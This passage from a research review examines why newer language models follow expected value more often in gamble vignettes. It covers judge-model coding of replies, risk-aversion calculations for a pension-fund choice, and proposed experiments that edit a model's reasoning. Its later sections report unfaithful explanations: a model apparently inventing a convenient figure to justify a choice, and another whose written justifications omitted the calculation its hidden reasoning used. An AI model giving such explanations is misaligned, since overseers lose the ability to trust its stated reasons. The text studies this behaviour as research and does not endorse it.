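A model that chooses the option with the lower expected value may have calculated both values and decided against the higher one, or it may never have calculated them. The choice is the same in both cases, but the model's explanation may differ, so Mikaelson and colleagues examined the explanations that models wrote in the vignette tests to find out why newer models follow expected value more often than older ones.

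### Sorting the explanations

The researchers used replies from an older and a newer model in each of seven families, taken from the vignettes and from the token gamble in which each token is worth $10 to a person. They examined all 13,538 replies in which the model chose the option with the lower expected value, along with a sample of those in which it chose the higher one.

Two other language models, Qwen3.7-Max and Inkling, classified each reply. They saw the question, the reply, the option chosen and the correct expected value, but not the name of the model that wrote the reply. The researchers measured agreement between these judges with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two judges always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Kappa ranged from 0.66 to 0.95 for the classifications they report. A third model helped settle disagreements by majority vote. High agreement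 doesn't rule out a mistake that all three judges share.

Eleven of the fourteen models stated an expected value in at least 93% of the replies that went against it. The exceptions were GPT-5.6 (62%), GPT-4o (52%) and Llama 3.3 (31%). Wrong arithmetic accounted for at most 5% of any model's replies against expected value, except in the GLM family, where it reached 11%.

Most of the older models could calculate the expected value but departed from it for some other reason. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 gave a larger share of replies that departed from the expected value because of the story than their successors did, partly because the older models departed from it more often overall. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that newer models are more consistent because they act on the expected value, not because they have learned to calculate it.

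That conclusion fits the GPT family less well.

| Share of replies | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| State an expected value, among choices against it | 52% | 62% |
| State an expected value, among all choices | 54% | 94% |
| Never engage with the story, among choices that follow expected value | 35% | 93% |

GPT-5.6 writes down the calculation far more often than GPT-4o did, which may explain part of the change in this family. But a model can identify the difference in expected value without giving a figure. In one published reply about the pension fund, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that the growth fund had higher expected returns, gave no number for them, and chose the fixed return.

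The last row of the table reflects a wider trend. In all seven families, the newer model ignored the story in a larger share of the replies that followed expected value. In six of them, it also mentioned the story less often in its conclusions.

When given numbers, most of the older models followed the first half of the calculation rule and computed the expected values, but they didn't always choose the option with the larger one. Choice noise doesn't explain this well, because a noisy chooser would often calculate correctly and then pick the other option for no apparent reason. These models usually gave a reason for their choice, and that reason was usually based on the story.

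### Two routes to the same choice

Mikaelson and colleagues found that models arrive at the option with the higher expected value in two ways. In the first, they consider only expected value. In the autonomy vignette, for example, Gemini 3.8 Flash had to choose between a guaranteed 34 independent decisions in every 100 and a gamble between 80 and 10. It calculated that the gamble averaged 45 and took it. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in two sentences.

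In the second, a model treats the higher expected value as a reason to choose an option, weighs other considerations against it, and decides the reason still holds. Claude Opus 5 did this when it chose the growth fund over a fixed 5%. It considered the manager's duty to the teachers and the harm a poor decade would do, but it called the fixed return "a false form of prudence" and pointed out that 5% would probably leave the fund short as well.

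Offering a range of sure amounts can't distinguish the two routes, but changing the facts could. For example, the prompt could say that the pension fund must cut pensions if it earns less than 4% a year. A model on the second route should then take the fixed 5% because it rules out a cut, while a model that only compares 7% with 5% should still choose the growth fund.

When models chose the option with the lower expected value, their explanations tended to include three kinds of consideration. One was a consequence not included in the stated numbers. Opus 5 chose a guaranteed 14 independent decisions over a gamble that would yield either 80 or 10, partly because the prompt mentioned errors that might trigger a safety review. It reasoned that a framework with such errors was unreliable even if no review followed, and that it could raise the problem with the people in charge if 14 proved too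 few.

Some models also distinguished between an amount and what it is worth. Opus 5 wrote, "I don't value independent decision-making for its own sake." Gemini 3.8 Flash reasoned similarly about pensions, writing that extra money adds little to retirees' lives once it has covered their basic needs, while a shortfall causes real hardship.

The third is a duty or rule, such as a fund manager's legal obligation to invest prudently. Unlike the other two, it doesn't fit easily into an expected-value calculation. Including the further consequences of each option gives a more complete expected value, and allowing for diminishing worth gives an expected utility. A model that the judges recorded as going against expected value may therefore have been trying to maximise a different quantity.

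However, the considerations don't reliably predict the choice. In two replies about choosing between the growth fund and a fixed 5%, Gemini 3.8 Flash began with the manager's duty to the teachers but made different choices. In one, it took the 5% because a decade of 2% returns would increase the pension fund's unpaid obligations. In the other, it chose the growth fund because most public pension systems assume a return of 6.5% to 7.5%, so a fixed 5% would almost guarantee a shortfall. Mikaelson and colleagues say they are very uncertain why a model gives one consideration more weight than another.

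### The pension fund in numbers

The pension vignette produced the most detailed calculations. In one version, the fixed fund returns 6% a year, so a dollar grows to 1.06¹⁰ = $1.79 after ten years. In the growth fund, a dollar is equally likely to grow to $3.11 (at 12% a year) or $1.22 (at 2%), which average $2.16. Someone who maximises expected wealth should therefore choose the growth fund.

So should someone with log utility over the final amount, who values the growth fund at √(3.11 × 1.22) = $1.95. But someone with a relative risk aversion of 2 values it at

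1 / (½ ÷ 3.11 + ½ ÷ 1.22) = $1.75

and should take the fixed 6%. The table shows how averse to risk an investor has to be for each fixed return to be the better choice.

| Fixed return a year | $1 after ten years | Fixed return is better if relative risk aversion is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.63 | 2.8 |
| 5.5% | $1.71 | 2.3 |
| 6% | $1.79 | 1.8 |
| 6.5% | $1.88 | 1.3 |
| 7% | $1.97 | 0.9 |
| 8% | $2.16 | about 0 |

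Opus 5 worked out most of these figures for the fixed 6% in one reply. It calculated the final amounts and their average, and an equivalent annual return of 6.9% for an investor with log utility. The average and the equivalent return both favoured the growth fund. Opus 5 still chose the fixed 6%, mainly on the grounds that pension obligations are largely fixed and a poor decade could force benefit cuts or higher contributions. The prompt doesn't contain these claims about pension funds. The choice is consistent with a relative risk aversion above 1.8, but Opus 5 didn't calculate anything at that level.

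Many models compared the fixed return with the growth fund's average annual return of 7%, which the researchers used as the vignette's expected value. But each year's growth factor is the tenth root of the final wealth (1.12 = 3.11^0.1), so averaging the two annual returns is the same as averaging wealth to the power 0.1, which is the utility function of someone with a relative risk aversion of 0.9. A model that switches at 7% is therefore risk-neutral about annual returns but almost as cautious about money as someone with log utility.

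Models that calculate more carefully have the reverse problem. A model that maximised expected wealth would choose the growth fund over a fixed 7.5%, and the researchers would count this as choosing the lower expected value.

Their first check on the arithmetic also flagged some replies as wrong because the models had calculated something more suitable than a simple average: expected wealth after compounding, a geometric mean (the $1.95 above is one) or expected log utility. The researchers found 82 such replies and counted them separately from mistakes. All but eight were about the pension fund. Newer models wrote 73 of them, including 33 from Gemini 3.8 Flash and 25 from GPT-5.6.

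In 53 of the 82, the model still chose the option with the higher expected value. This doesn't show whether the models followed their own results, because the option with the higher expected wealth can have the lower expected log utility. When the fixed return is 7.5%, for example, the growth fund has higher expected wealth but lower expected log utility.

Very few replies are like this, but they are evidence against a simple rule that computes the same average for any pair of numbers. They fit the exercise reading better, because finance textbooks teach all three methods. We would also expect them from a model that cares about the teachers' final wealth and has picked a suitable way to measure it.

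A more sophisticated formula also gives a model more freedom, as two Opus 5 replies about a fixed 5% return show. In one, the model assumed a relative risk aversion of about 5 and correctly concluded that the fixed return was better, since an investor with that much risk aversion would value the growth fund at only about 3.7% a year.

In the other reply, Opus 5 said the growth fund was worth about 5.9% a year even at a relative risk aversion of 10, and argued from this that any reasonable investor would prefer it. In the vignette, a single coin flip decides the return for all ten years, so the correct figure is about 2.8%, well below the fixed 5%. The 5.9% would be right if a separate flip decided each year's return. The answer can therefore depend on the assumed level of risk aversion, much as it can depend on an invented probability when a question states no odds.

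### Stated reasons and actual causes

Opus 5 may have preferred the growth fund because of the mistaken 5.9%, or it may have produced a convenient figure for a fund it already favoured. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what led to the choice. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that models' explanations are often unfaithful. They read the replies that users would see, not the hidden reasoning that some models write first. Ge and colleagues found that asking for an explanation can change a model's choice, so the explanations may not describe how a model decides when it answers without explaining.

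A visible reply can leave out a calculation. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes a test in which language models served on an expert panel. For one question, they had to give the average ransom across all successful attacks. The background sheet gave a payment rate of 30% and an average of $550,000 when victims paid, so the expected value was 0.3 × $550,000 = $165,000.

Claude Opus 4.1 answered as five personas. In three cases, its hidden reasoning started from $165,000, but its written justifications included neither this figure nor the payment rate, only phrases such as "modest increases". Someone who read only the justifications would have concluded that the model hadn't calculated an expected value.

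The same problem could affect the comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5.6. GPT-4o has no built-in thinking mode, so any deliberation it puts into words appears in its reply. GPT-5.6's hidden reasoning can cover the teachers' pensions even when its reply is just two sentences of arithmetic. Mikaelson and colleagues left built-in reasoning at its default setting in their other tests of frontier models. If they did so here, part of the rise from 35% to 93% may reflect a change in what appears in the replies rather than in the reasoning behind them.

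*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) examines when reasoning models decide whether to call an external tool. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, and it predicted the decision with high confidence, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. When they altered the activations to push the model towards the opposite decision, its behaviour changed in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The written reasoning often contained a justification for the new decision instead of objections to it.

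If gambles work the same way, Opus 5 could favour one of the funds from the start and then choose a level of risk aversion to match. But deciding whether to use a tool may need no arithmetic, and a model is less likely to have worked out before it starts writing whether a 37% chance of $286 is worth more than a sure $104.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied when a model settles on a decision as it reasons. They had gpt-oss-20b move through a small maze and write out its reasoning before each step. They interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a direction immediately. Its preferred direction typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. When the text contained a clear decision, the preference had almost always settled before that decision appeared, typically about 520 tokens earlier.

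A model may therefore write a long list of reasons after its choice is settled. But the first half of the reasoning still mattered, because the model's preferred direction changed six times on average before it settled. Okcu and colleagues also moved reasoning text from one decision into another, and the model's forced choices followed the moved text, so written reasoning can control what a model does, at least in a maze.

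*Why2Speak* (2026) found a smaller effect in a model that had to decide whether to intervene in a situation or hold back. Without any reasoning, the model intervened almost every time. Cutting the reasoning short changed many of its decisions, but replacing the missing text with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Much of the effect evidently came from disrupting the usual format. After the researchers allowed for this, the content of the reasoning had a modest influence.

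### Changing the calculation

Expected-value calculations and risk-neutral choices often occur together in the replies, but this does not show that the written calculation causes the choice. No one appears to have published an experiment that edits, removes or inserts such a calculation in a model's reasoning and then records which gamble the model chooses.

Tak and colleagues came closest to showing that a model's written reasoning affects its choices. They induced fear by altering a model's activations, which gave its written reasoning an emotional tone and made it gamble less. But because the intervention changed the model's internal state and not just the text, the change in reasoning may not have caused the change in choices.

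Wu and colleagues published sample answers in which a model calculated and answered a question in one case and did neither in another. These samples also don't establish whether calculating caused the model to answer, because whatever led it to calculate may also have made it more willing to answer.

Researchers could directly test whether a model's choice depends on its written calculation by offering it a sure $9 or a 50% chance of $20. They would let the model reason until it had written that the gamble was worth $10, change the figure to $8, and let it continue. If it then took the sure $9, the choice would depend on the written figure. If it still gambled, it might have ignored the figure or noticed the mistake and recalculated.

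Deleting the calculation would be a weaker test. In experiments reported in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), models could often still reach the correct answer when a single reasoning step was removed or altered, because other steps repeated the same information. Researchers would therefore have to remove every sentence that stated or implied the expected value, and compare the result with filler of the same length.

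Such edits could also help to distinguish a settled preference from a habit. GPT-5.6 usually follows expected value in the vignettes without mentioning the story. Researchers could insert a few sentences into its reasoning about the medical vignette, noting that half of the patients on the riskier drug would live only two more years. Inserted sentences might act as a hint about the desired answer, so other runs would need equally long arguments for the riskier drug. A model with a settled preference for the higher average should choose the same drug in both cases. If GPT-5.6 switched to the safer drug only after the sentences about the patients who die early, its usual choice would depend on leaving those patients out of its reasoning.
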